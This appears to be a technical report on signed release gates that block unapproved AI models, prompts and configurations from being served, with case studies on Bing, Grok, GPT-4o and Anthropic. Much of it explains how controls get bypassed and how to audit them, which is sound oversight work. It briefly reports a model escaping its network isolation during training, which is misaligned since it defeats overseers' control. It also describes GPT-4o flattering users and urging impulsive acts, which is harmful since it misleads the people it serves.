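### Warning mode

In warning mode, the gate runs its checks and records the result, but the model starts even if a check fails. Under the proposal for KServe, the open-source serving platform, a failed check would appear in the service's status, as an event, and in a metric. Kliukovkin describes warning mode as a temporary state for existing services and warns that it provides no integrity guarantee.

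If the gate only warns the security team, customers still get the wrong model when an attacker replaces release 7 in storage. Even if someone reads the warning within ten minutes, customers have been using the replacement in the meantime. An employee in a hurry to launch may also ignore the warning.

Warning mode still helps predict how the gate will behave once it can refuse models. A warning about a missing approval means someone has to approve the model or remove it. A warning that the check couldn't finish points to a fault in the gate. If one check in 200 doesn't finish, enforcement would block about one legitimate start in 200, so the developer should fix the fault before turning on enforcement.

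The developer can also use this period to improve the gate's messages. Spradlin and colleagues advise explaining in each refusal what went wrong and how to fix it. Google abandoned an early policy language because it was too flexible to produce such messages. For release 7, "this approval covers research, but the service requires public API" would help an engineer more than "does not meet policy", and might keep an engineer in a hurry from trying to bypass the gate.

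### Enforcing the check and closing exceptions

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends starting webhooks that edit requests in a test namespace, then extending them to other namespaces while watching for problems. A model developer could similarly start with an internal service that has few users. The public API should follow soon after, because an unapproved model could do more harm there.

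Kliukovkin's proposal would also let a platform team enforce verification one namespace at a time. Only people with cluster-wide permissions could change a namespace's setting, so that a careless team couldn't put its own service back into warning mode unnoticed.

New services shouldn't start with an exception. Lees and Chuvakin suggest writing policies that cover a whole part of the organisation, so they apply to a new project as soon as someone creates it. They also find that enforcement is easier when one central team controls the path to production.

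Each remaining exception needs an owner, a reason and an end date. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* explains that a single exemption in a monitoring policy can cover every image in a directory and its subdirectories. Anyone who can write to such a directory can add an image that the monitor will not check.

### Why every failure has to block the start

Even in enforcing mode, the gate sometimes can't complete a check. If it fails open, the model starts anyway, so people can avoid the check by breaking it. An attacker who controls the model store could delete a signature. An insider could flood the gate with requests until it stopped responding, and then start candidate 3. A missing signature or a crashed verifier therefore has to block the start, just as an invalid signature does.

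Kubernetes' *Secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) gives the same reason for failing closed, but warns that doing so can disrupt the cluster. It suggests a compromise in which critical controls fail closed and less critical ones may fail open. On a model cluster, the approval check is critical, while a rule requiring a billing label on every job is not.

Common tools have different defaults. Kubernetes rejects a request if a webhook fails, unless an administrator changes the setting. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* explains that Google's hosted Binary Authorization allows a deployment if its own backend is unavailable, and records a "fail open" event. This spares customers an outage when Google has a fault, but the image runs unchecked. A developer relying on Binary Authorization needs a second check, for instance in the model server.

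Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a container image gate that fails closed in production at a payments company. The gate has ten seconds to check all the images in a request. If it runs out of time, Kubernetes rejects the request. Block does let the gate fail open in system namespaces, and has an alert for when that happens.

### Keeping the gate from causing outages

When the gate is down, new copies of a model can't start, but the copies already running continue to answer users. A gate that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. Users notice only if new copies have to start during those minutes, for example because a machine has failed or traffic is rising. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping spare copies running.

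Kubernetes also recommends short time limits and spreading requests across several instances of a webhook. If each of two instances is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, or about four minutes a month. But instances that run the same code and read the same policy often fail together.

Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on such a failure in Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies such as quotas. On May 29, 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control and rolled out the code region by region. The rollout didn't reveal a fault in the code because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

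Google promised to make Service Control fail open, according to a copy of the report posted by Ventrata, a booking-software company. That is reasonable for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds one does little harm. This remedy won't work for a model gate, but its administrators can send each policy change to one cluster first and confirm that the gate still works there.

The same outage delayed Google's first public notice by about an hour, because it had also disabled the system for posting notices. Some customers lost their monitoring too. The gate's alarms and override procedure should therefore run on systems that don't depend on the gate or its cluster.

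A gate that runs on the cluster it protects can also block its own recovery. If its machine fails, the replacement gate may need approval from the one that is down. Kubernetes recommends excluding the gate's own namespace from the check. Jobs in that namespace then start unchecked, so it should have no AI chips, and only the gate's administrators should be able to start jobs in it.

Other failures have more ordinary causes. In Kliukovkin's tests, KServe's storage initializer ran out of memory while downloading the 140 GB model until he raised its memory limit fourfold. An enforcing gate that ran inside the initializer would crash with it and block an approved release.

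Block reduces the load on its gate by checking a request's images in parallel and caching the results. The cache leaves out temporary failures, such as those caused by a slow registry, so the next attempt gets a fresh check. It keeps definite refusals, such as one for a missing signature, for up to an hour. With a similar cache, a model gate could keep refusing release 7 for an hour if an engineer tried to start it just before the reviewers signed.

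The gate will also fail less often if it depends on fewer services. Google's policy engine originally used each program's digest to look up its provenance in a database. Many builds produced the same empty file, so that file's digest had millions of records, and checking them took far longer than the 100-millisecond target. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance record with the deployment request. An engineer could send release 7's approval the same way, since the gate verifies the signatures wherever the approval comes from.

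### Emergency overrides

Even a well-run gate may sometimes block an approved model during an outage. Google's emergency procedure for ordinary software requires a written justification but apparently no second person. For models, the invented developer could set stricter rules:

- An on-call engineer and an approver from outside the launching team must both agree.
- They record a reason, and the override covers only one model digest on one service.
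- The override ends automatically after four hours, unless both people renew it.
- Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it within two working days.

The override needs to end automatically because people forget to clean up after an emergency. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes an override that an engineer requests with a label in the pod's specification. To end it, someone has to delete the pod, remove the label and reset the policy by hand. If the label stays in the specification, the next pod started from it will also bypass the check.

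The expiry has to apply to the running model as well as to new starts. When the four hours end, a program should stop the model or replace it with one that passes the gate. This could interrupt the service again, so the on-call engineer should get a warning an hour beforehand.

The procedure also has to distinguish a broken gate from an unapproved model. If the gate is down, the two people can verify release 7's approval on a separate machine and override only the broken check. If the reviewers haven't approved the model, an outage doesn't make it safer, so the approvers should still have to give a short approval with the usual two signatures.

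Spradlin and colleagues advise that every override should raise an alarm and be audited promptly. This is practical only if overrides are rare, because a malicious one would be hard to notice among dozens of routine ones. Frequent overrides may also indicate a fault in the gate. If engineers keep using them because the check times out during large launches, the developer should fix the check.

### Withdrawing an approval

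The reviewers may need to withdraw an approval before it expires, perhaps because users have found a way around release 7's refusals. The approval's signature will still verify, so the gate needs a separate record of withdrawals. The developer could publish a signed and dated list of withdrawn approvals. The gate should refuse every start if its copy of the list is more than, say, an hour old. Otherwise an attacker could keep release 7 available by blocking updates to the list.

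One approver should be enough to withdraw an approval, because the others can restore it if the withdrawal was a mistake. Restoring it should take two signatures, like the original approval. After a withdrawal, administrators also have to clear the gate's cache, or the gate may admit new copies of release 7 based on an earlier check.

Blocking new copies from starting doesn't stop those already running. According to Google Cloud, running pods continue after an administrator updates an enforcement policy, even if the new policy would block them. Its monitoring service checks running pods at least every 24 hours and logs those whose attestations are no longer valid, but doesn't stop them. Suppose the reviewers withdraw release 7 at 9:00 on Monday, when 340 copies are serving the public API. All 340 could still be answering customers on Tuesday morning, and would continue until someone acted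 on the log.

If nobody acts, the API also becomes less reliable. Over time, copies crash or lose their machines, and the gate blocks their replacements. Each remaining copy then handles more requests, while customers are still using the model that the reviewers withdrew.

A full withdrawal therefore takes several steps:

1. Add the approval to the withdrawn list and clear the gate's cache.
2. Stop sending customers' requests to release 7. The API's front end can do this before anyone shuts down a server.
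3. Start an approved replacement, if there is one.
4. Stop every process that reports release 7's digest, including batch jobs and copies in partners' clouds.
5. Search again until no process reports that digest.

If the danger is serious, the API has to go offline without waiting for a replacement. The reviewers should make that decision, because the service's owners have a strong interest in keeping it running. A fast shutdown seems feasible, since OpenAI's Control Room can stop output from research workloads within 35 seconds.

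### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer should test the gate by trying to start models that it ought to refuse. Reading the gate's policy isn't enough, because the policy may not apply to every service. A small, harmless model is enough for the test, since the gate's rules are the same for models of any size.

| Test | How the reviewer prepares it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model | Obtain a valid test approval | It starts |
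| Unsigned model | Leave out the signatures | The gate refuses it |
| Altered model | Change one byte of a weight file after approval | The data-path check refuses it |
| Expired approval | Obtain an approval that lasts one hour, then try before and after it ends | Only the first attempt succeeds |
| Wrong use | Submit a model approved for research to the public API | The gate refuses it |
| Broken verifier | Cut the verifier's connection in a test namespace | The gate refuses even an approved model |
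| Withdrawn approval | Start the model, then withdraw its approval | The running copy stops and a new one can't start |

The approved model is a control, because a gate that refused everything would pass most of the other tests. Each test should change only one thing, and the reviewer should read the reason for each refusal. If the expired approval is also for the wrong use, the refusal doesn't show that the gate checks dates. The reviewer should repeat the tests through every route in the inventory.

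Block runs similar tests on every proposed change to its gate's code. It starts containers with a correct signature, a signature from the wrong key, the wrong build information, and no signature. It signs the images during the test and puts them in real local registries, so the test includes fetching the signatures. Block then reads each decision from Kubernetes' audit log.

These tests only cover the gate when the reviewer runs them, and an administrator could put a service back into warning mode the next day. Kubernetes recommends reviewing webhook settings regularly, either by hand or with an automatic scanner. For a model gate, the reviewer should also examine every change to the settings since the previous review, and who approved it.

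The reviewer can then compare the digests of all running models with the current approvals. Each server should log the approval it relied on and the digest it computed when loading the model, not just a file path. When Google built a similar check for its own clusters, job requests contained only references to some of the information, so engineers had to combine three sets of logs to reconstruct what was running. A server that reports no digest should count as unapproved until someone establishes what it is serving.

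Google Cloud's monitoring service writes no log entry when every image passes, so an empty log could mean either that every image passed or that the monitor isn't working. The service's "always deny" check should produce an entry for every pod it covers, so a reviewer can apply it to a test pod to confirm that the monitor and its alerts work.

Finally, the reviewer should count how often models started without a successful check. Google Cloud's audit logs separate blocked deployments, emergency overrides, starts allowed because the gate was unavailable, and starts allowed in dry-run mode. Any override that lacks two named people or a completed review is a failure. If a model started while the gate was unavailable, the reviewer should check it afterwards. The number of blocked deployments is harder to interpret, since a low number could mean that staff follow the rules or that they bypass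 the gate.

An internal reviewer can run these tests more often and may know about routes that an outsider would miss. An outside reviewer depends less on the people who want to launch, but needs enough access to test the system directly. The consultants who reviewed Google's Private AI Compute didn't always have that access.

### Why 28 of 400 processes decide the result

Suppose the invented developer's inventory lists 400 serving processes, and the gate covers 372 of them, or 93%. These include 340 processes behind the public API and 32 research machines that accept only research approvals. The other 28 have no gate:

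| Ungated route | Processes | Who can start a model there | What the model could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight batch jobs | 14 | Engineers on the data team | Customers' documents |
| Partner's cloud | 8 | The partner's staff | The partner's customers |
| Internal chat tool | 4 | The tool's maintainers | Employees and code repositories |
| Workstations with AI chips | 2 | Their owners | Anyone the owner gives access |

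For mistakes, 93% coverage is quite good. Suppose that staff try to start an unapproved model 20 times in one year. Fourteen attempts are mistakes spread evenly over all 400 processes, and the gate should stop about 13 of them. The other six come from people who want to avoid the review and know which processes have no gate, so the gate stops none of them. In total, about seven of the 20 attempts succeed, or 35%.

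If the developer gates the batch jobs next, coverage rises to 96.5%, and the mistakes that get through fall from one a year to about one every two years on average. Even at 99% coverage, all six deliberate attempts could still succeed if the people making them can use the partner's cloud, the chat tool or a workstation.

This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because not every route suits every purpose. Someone who wants public API customers to use candidate 3 gains little from starting it in the internal chat tool. If the API's front end sends requests only to the 340 gated processes, the developer can already enforce sign-off for the public API, but not yet for employee use, batch processing or the partner's customers. A reviewer should report coverage separately for each group of users and sensitive systems, and treat a group as protected only when no ungated process can reach it.

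The figure of 400 is also only as reliable as the inventory. If an engineer runs a model on a rented machine that nobody listed, true coverage is below 93%. The reviewer should compile at least part of the inventory independently, for example from bills for rented chips.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish much more about who approves a model than about what stops an unapproved one from running. Google's account of Binary Authorization for Borg describes enforcement in the most detail, but it covers programs and their configuration. OpenAI has described reviews before employee use and public release, but has not said publicly whether its serving machines check for a signed decision.

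In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced stricter safeguards and more than 100 security controls. These include two-party authorization for access to model weights, stricter change management, and lists of programs allowed to run on endpoints. Anthropic's report on these safeguards also mentions limits on outbound bandwidth.

Most of these controls make weights harder to steal. A limit on outgoing data would slow a thief trying to copy 140 GB, but it wouldn't prevent an employee from serving candidate 3 inside the company's own network. Change management comes closest to a release gate, since it could require a second person to approve a new deployment. But the term doesn't specify whether a machine enforces that approval or whether it covers the model's files.

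No AI developer appears to have published the share of its serving processes that require a signed release approval, or how often staff override that check. Publishing a list of ungated routes would help an attacker, but a developer could give the full list to an outside auditor and publish only the totals, the number of overrides and the date of the last successful tests.

### What the law requires

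None of the main laws on frontier AI appears to require a signed gate. They focus on whether a developer has a safety framework and follows it. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model, uses internal governance to ensure that staff carry out the process, and protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification. A developer can probably meet these duties with meetings, written decisions, access controls and audits.

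New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to adopt a framework, protect their models, and proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they don't have to make serving machines verify that judgment.

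Illinois' SB 315 introduces audits. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its published framework has a clear reason to test a gate only if the framework promises one. Otherwise, the auditor could still ask how the developer knows that no unapproved model is running. The developer would have a much stronger answer if it compared digests with approvals than if it relied on a file of meeting notes.

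This approach gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a company promises that every serving process requires a signed approval, one forgotten batch job could put it in breach. A company that promises only "appropriate governance" takes less legal risk, even if its controls are weaker. Regulators could reduce this incentive by asking all large developers for the same evidence, such as the results of attempts to start an unapproved model.

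## Which real deployment failures the gate would have stopped

A gate can pass every test with a harmless model and still be of little use if it doesn't block the kinds of failures developers actually have. Four public cases contain enough detail to check whether a gate would have stopped them. In two, someone reportedly released a model or prompt to users without the required approval. In the other two, the company followed its own procedure and users still got a faulty product.

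Suppose that each company had the gate designed for release 7, the invented chat model, with its two-approver rule, signed configuration and data-path check.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says the board's processes date from 2021. The two companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before it was first released or deployed in another product. GPT-4 was among the models they reviewed.

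In a 2024 New York Times report reprinted by NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, but did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before its odd behaviour became front-page news.

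Microsoft's account seems to have changed. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had tested a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". In 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, with the approval of a predecessor to the safety board. The New Yorker investigated the episode in April 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft afterwards confirmed the GPT-4 test, and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

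The confirmation deserves some caution because Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, is summarizing another publication's work. The commentator Zvi also treats the test as confirmed in *OpenAI #16*. The test probably happened roughly as Kokotajlo described.

If so, the failure was a skipped review, because Microsoft gave the public a model that reviewers hadn't approved for that use. The gate would have required an approval attestation for the digest of that version of GPT-4, with "public test, Bing, India" as its permitted use. Without one, it would have blocked the job from starting. For a joint board, the policy should also require a signature from each company, so that neither could approve a test alone.

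The gate would have had to run on Microsoft's machines. A gate on OpenAI's own clusters would never have received the request, and Microsoft's administrators could have switched off a gate that Microsoft controlled. OpenAI would have had a stronger position if it had supplied only encrypted weights and kept part of the decryption key.

It is also unclear who had the authority to approve the test in 2022. Shaw's mention of a predecessor does not fit easily with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes date from 2021. A gate would have forced the companies to settle this early, because they would have had to list the people whose signatures it accepted.

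The gate's log would have been useful even if the gate couldn't block a model. The public dispute over which model Bing was running lasted about two years. If each server had logged the digest of the model it loaded, Microsoft could have settled the question by comparing that digest with OpenAI's manifest.

### Approvals that existed only by report

Two other episodes at OpenAI involve an executive's word about what reviewers or lawyers had agreed to.

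*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, describes the first failure. In winter 2022, Altman, the chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

This account comes from insiders and doesn't establish whether OpenAI deployed the other two enhancements. If someone had tried to, the gate would have blocked both, because only one of the three enhancements had an approval. The directors could also have checked what Altman told them by asking to see three signed statements.

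The second episode came up in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, Futurism reported. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her doesn't establish that the model skipped its review.

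Under the policy for release 7, a spoken waiver has no effect. Murati wouldn't have needed to work out whose account of the lawyers' advice was right, because the job would have needed two signatures from different roles, and the legal lead could supply only one. But an executive who misreports legal advice can also misreport it to the approvers, who might then sign in good faith. Requiring the lawyers to sign their own statement that a model is exempt, with the model's digest in it, would help.

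The testimony is new, but it concerns an older release. It is hard to find a well-documented case from 2026 in which a developer served a model outside the scope its reviewers had approved. The OpenAI model that got past its network isolation in September isn't one, because it was in training, where OpenAI meant it to be. It exceeded its permissions through its actions, which a check on a model's files can't prevent.

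### Grok's system prompt

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement that IT-Online reproduces. Grok then included "white genocide" theories about South Africa in its answers to users. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts.

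This was apparently the second such change in three months, since xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). xAI didn't clarify whether the May change also led Grok to question the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. Outsiders have only xAI's account of how any of this happened.

On that account, the weights stayed the same and someone changed Grok's prompt without review. A gate that checked only the weights would have let the altered Grok start, but checking the signed configuration, which covers the prompt, would have caught the change.

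As with weights sent to a running server, a new prompt may arrive without a new job for admission control to refuse. The check then has to be in the program that places the prompt before each conversation:

```
change_prompt(new, current, service):
  if a valid approval covers digest(new) for this service:
    use new
  otherwise:
    keep current
    alert the reviewers
```

Refusing a new prompt is less disruptive than most refusals because the chatbot continues with its last approved prompt. An error in the check doesn't take the service offline, and an attacker who breaks the check can't get a new prompt accepted.

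The result still depends on who can sign. If an automated service signed every prompt that reached the main code repository, an employee who got around code review would have received a valid signature, so a second person has to sign each change personally. Since prompts change often, one trained reviewer who didn't write the edit is probably enough for ordinary wording, but removing a safety restriction should require the two approvers.

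xAI promised additional checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but they can't tell whether Grok is using the published text. An auditor could, if the servers logged the digest of the prompt they had in use.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its review

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually candid about how this version came to be released.

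The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through the normal review. It generally scored well on prepared test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive results and launched, a decision it now says was wrong.

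The new weights were reviewed, but the review was mistaken. With a gate in place, the approvers would presumably have signed the new manifest based on the same results, and every server would have admitted the model.

A stricter policy might have refused the model by requiring a signed sycophancy evaluation for its digest, since no such evaluation existed. But to write that rule, OpenAI would have had to see sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, and it recognized this only after the launch. The gate could also have required the expert testers' signature. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good, and requiring a signature would be one way to enforce this. It is far from certain, though, that the testers would have withheld their signature over a vague feeling.

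The gate could even have slowed the repair. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A gate that covers the system prompt would have required someone to sign the change late on Sunday night, so a developer that adopts one needs a reviewer on call. The rollback would also have required a current approval for the previous version.

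OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. With the gate, someone has to decide on every new version, even those that look too small to review.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Between August and early September 2025, three faults intermittently degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces all three to the infrastructure that runs the models, so the weights would have matched their signed manifests throughout.

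The first fault, which began on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

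No check at start-up would have caught this routing mistake, since each server could have been running exactly what its approval allowed. A server could also compare each request with the use it was approved for and send short requests back to the router, but that goes well beyond admission control. With that check, if the router had kept making the same mistake, users would have seen errors instead of poor answers.

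The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third came from new code for choosing each next token. The code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. An operation meant to find the most probable tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

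The wrong setting would have changed the digest of the signed configuration, and the new code would have changed the digest of the container image. The gate would have rejected both until the approvers signed again. They probably would have signed, because Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups, and none of these caught the faults in time. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so evaluators could have tested the exact container they were about to approve and seen nothing wrong.

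Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and it deployed the second and third faults on TPUs. The gate might have had a better chance of catching them if each approval listed the chips it covers and the gate required a signed evaluation from each kind. Anthropic's own remedy is to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems, which would also cover faults that arise after a server starts.

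The gate's log would have helped with the diagnosis. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes. A list of the new digests from August 25 and 26 would have given the engineers two changes to investigate early. They would still have missed the traffic change of August 29, unless Anthropic had also signed the router's configuration.

### Skipped reviews and mistaken ones

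Two skipped reviews and two mistaken ones don't show which failure is more common, because companies tend to explain the failures that their users noticed. A skipped review that harmed nobody is likely to stay private.

An invented calculation gives some idea of what is at stake. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its served models, of which 100 contain a serious fault. Staff skip the review for 50 changes, and reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the changes they do see. If skipped changes are as likely to be faulty as any others, 5 of the 50 contain a fault, and the number of faulty changes that reach users is

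5 + 0.3 × 95 = 33.5

A perfect gate sends all 1,000 changes to the reviewers, so 0.3 × 100 = 30 faulty ones get through, a reduction of only about a tenth. The second column of results below assumes instead that half of the skipped changes are faulty.

| Faulty changes that reach users | Skipped changes are typical | Half of skipped changes are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 33.5 | 47.5 |
| Perfect gate | 30 | 30 |
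| No gate, but reviewers catch 80% | 24 | 40 |

The developer gains more from better evaluations than from the gate if people skip reviews at random, because they forget or paste the wrong path. The gate helps more if people skip reviews because they expect a refusal, which seems closer to the India test, where OpenAI had reportedly advised against going ahead.

### The objection that a gate enforces only a formality

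A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that the gate protects the wrong thing, because it guarantees that two people signed but not that they read what they signed. An approver may sign a report they haven't finished reading if their manager has already announced the launch date.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a good example of the pressure. Staff had only nine days to test the model's safety, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024). An OpenAI representative quoted by Sun Journal conceded that the time was tight but said the testing team had top executives' full support. The team rehearsed for weeks before the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. It also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming.

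The fallback is a sensible idea for a gate as well. If the reviewers have already signed an approval for an earlier version, they can refuse the new one without cancelling the launch, so a refusal disrupts the company much less. The gate could also enforce a minimum period, such as 14 days, between the start of the evaluation and the approval. Because the evaluation has to list the model's digest, the period can't start until the final files exist, and rehearsals on earlier versions don't count. But evaluators can waste 14 days as easily as nine, and urgent fixes would need a separate rule.

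Money adds to the pressure on approvers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his shares in the company were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. An approver in a similar position has a personal stake in the launches they judge, and no signature scheme removes that conflict of interest.

A related objection is that signatures could make matters worse. Colleagues can readily see that an evaluation in a shared document is weak, but once two executives have signed it and 340 servers have verified the signatures, they may assume that someone examined the model closely. The GPT-4o update would have carried the same valid signatures as a thoroughly tested release. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring the approval to list untested risks and any objections from testers. Each approver would then have to sign below a line such as "no test for sycophancy; some testers uneasy".

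The sceptic is largely right about the GPT-4o update and the faults at Anthropic. But in the India test and the change to Grok's prompt, someone had skipped the formality, and enforcing it would probably have kept the model or the prompt from users.

### What a name and a date add

The best defense of the gate is that a named, dated approval makes a bad decision traceable. OpenAI wrote "we decided" in its account of the GPT-4o launch, which is normal in a public statement. Inside the company, a signed approval would record who accepted the model, when, and based on which report. An investigator could then check whether the testers' doubts had reached the approvers, which would show whether the procedure or the approvers' judgment needs to improve. Over several years, a developer could also count how many of each approver's decisions it later had to reverse.

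A signature requirement also gives a reluctant approver some power. A manager can ignore a worried email, but needs the signature to launch. Replacing the approver means editing the gate's list of signers, which requires a second person and creates a separate dated entry.

Traceability helps only if someone acts on the findings. Kokotajlo says the safety board knew about the India test and let the rollout continue. According to Madhyamam, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". A signed record would have made the facts harder to dispute, but the board apparently already knew enough to act.

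Naming approvers can also do harm. Several OpenAI employees anonymously endorsed a 2024 open letter about safety because they feared retaliation. Approvers can't stay anonymous even if they refuse to sign, since everyone can see whose signature is missing. If a company punishes refusals, naming its approvers may make them sign more readily and scrutinize less. They need written protection and someone outside the launching team, such as a board committee, to whom they can report pressure.

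The table below compares the cases, assuming that the gate covered every machine involved and that the accounts of skipped review are accurate.

| Case | What changed | Review | Signed item and rule that could cause a refusal | Likely result with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Permitted use: an unreleased model went to the public | Skipped | Approval for that digest and use, with a signature from each company | Refused, if Microsoft couldn't switch the gate off |
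| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Skipped | Signed configuration, which must match the prompt in use | Refused, if the check also covers running servers |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | Mistaken | Signed sycophancy evaluation, which OpenAI didn't yet require | Admitted |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | Routing of requests | Mistaken | None at start-up; a check of each request against the server's approved use | Admitted |
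| Claude setting on TPU servers, August 2025 | Serving configuration | Mistaken | Signed configuration, with an evaluation on each kind of chip | Delayed, then probably admitted |
| Claude token selection, August 2025 | Serving software | Mistaken | Container signature, with an evaluation on each kind of chip | Delayed, then probably admitted |
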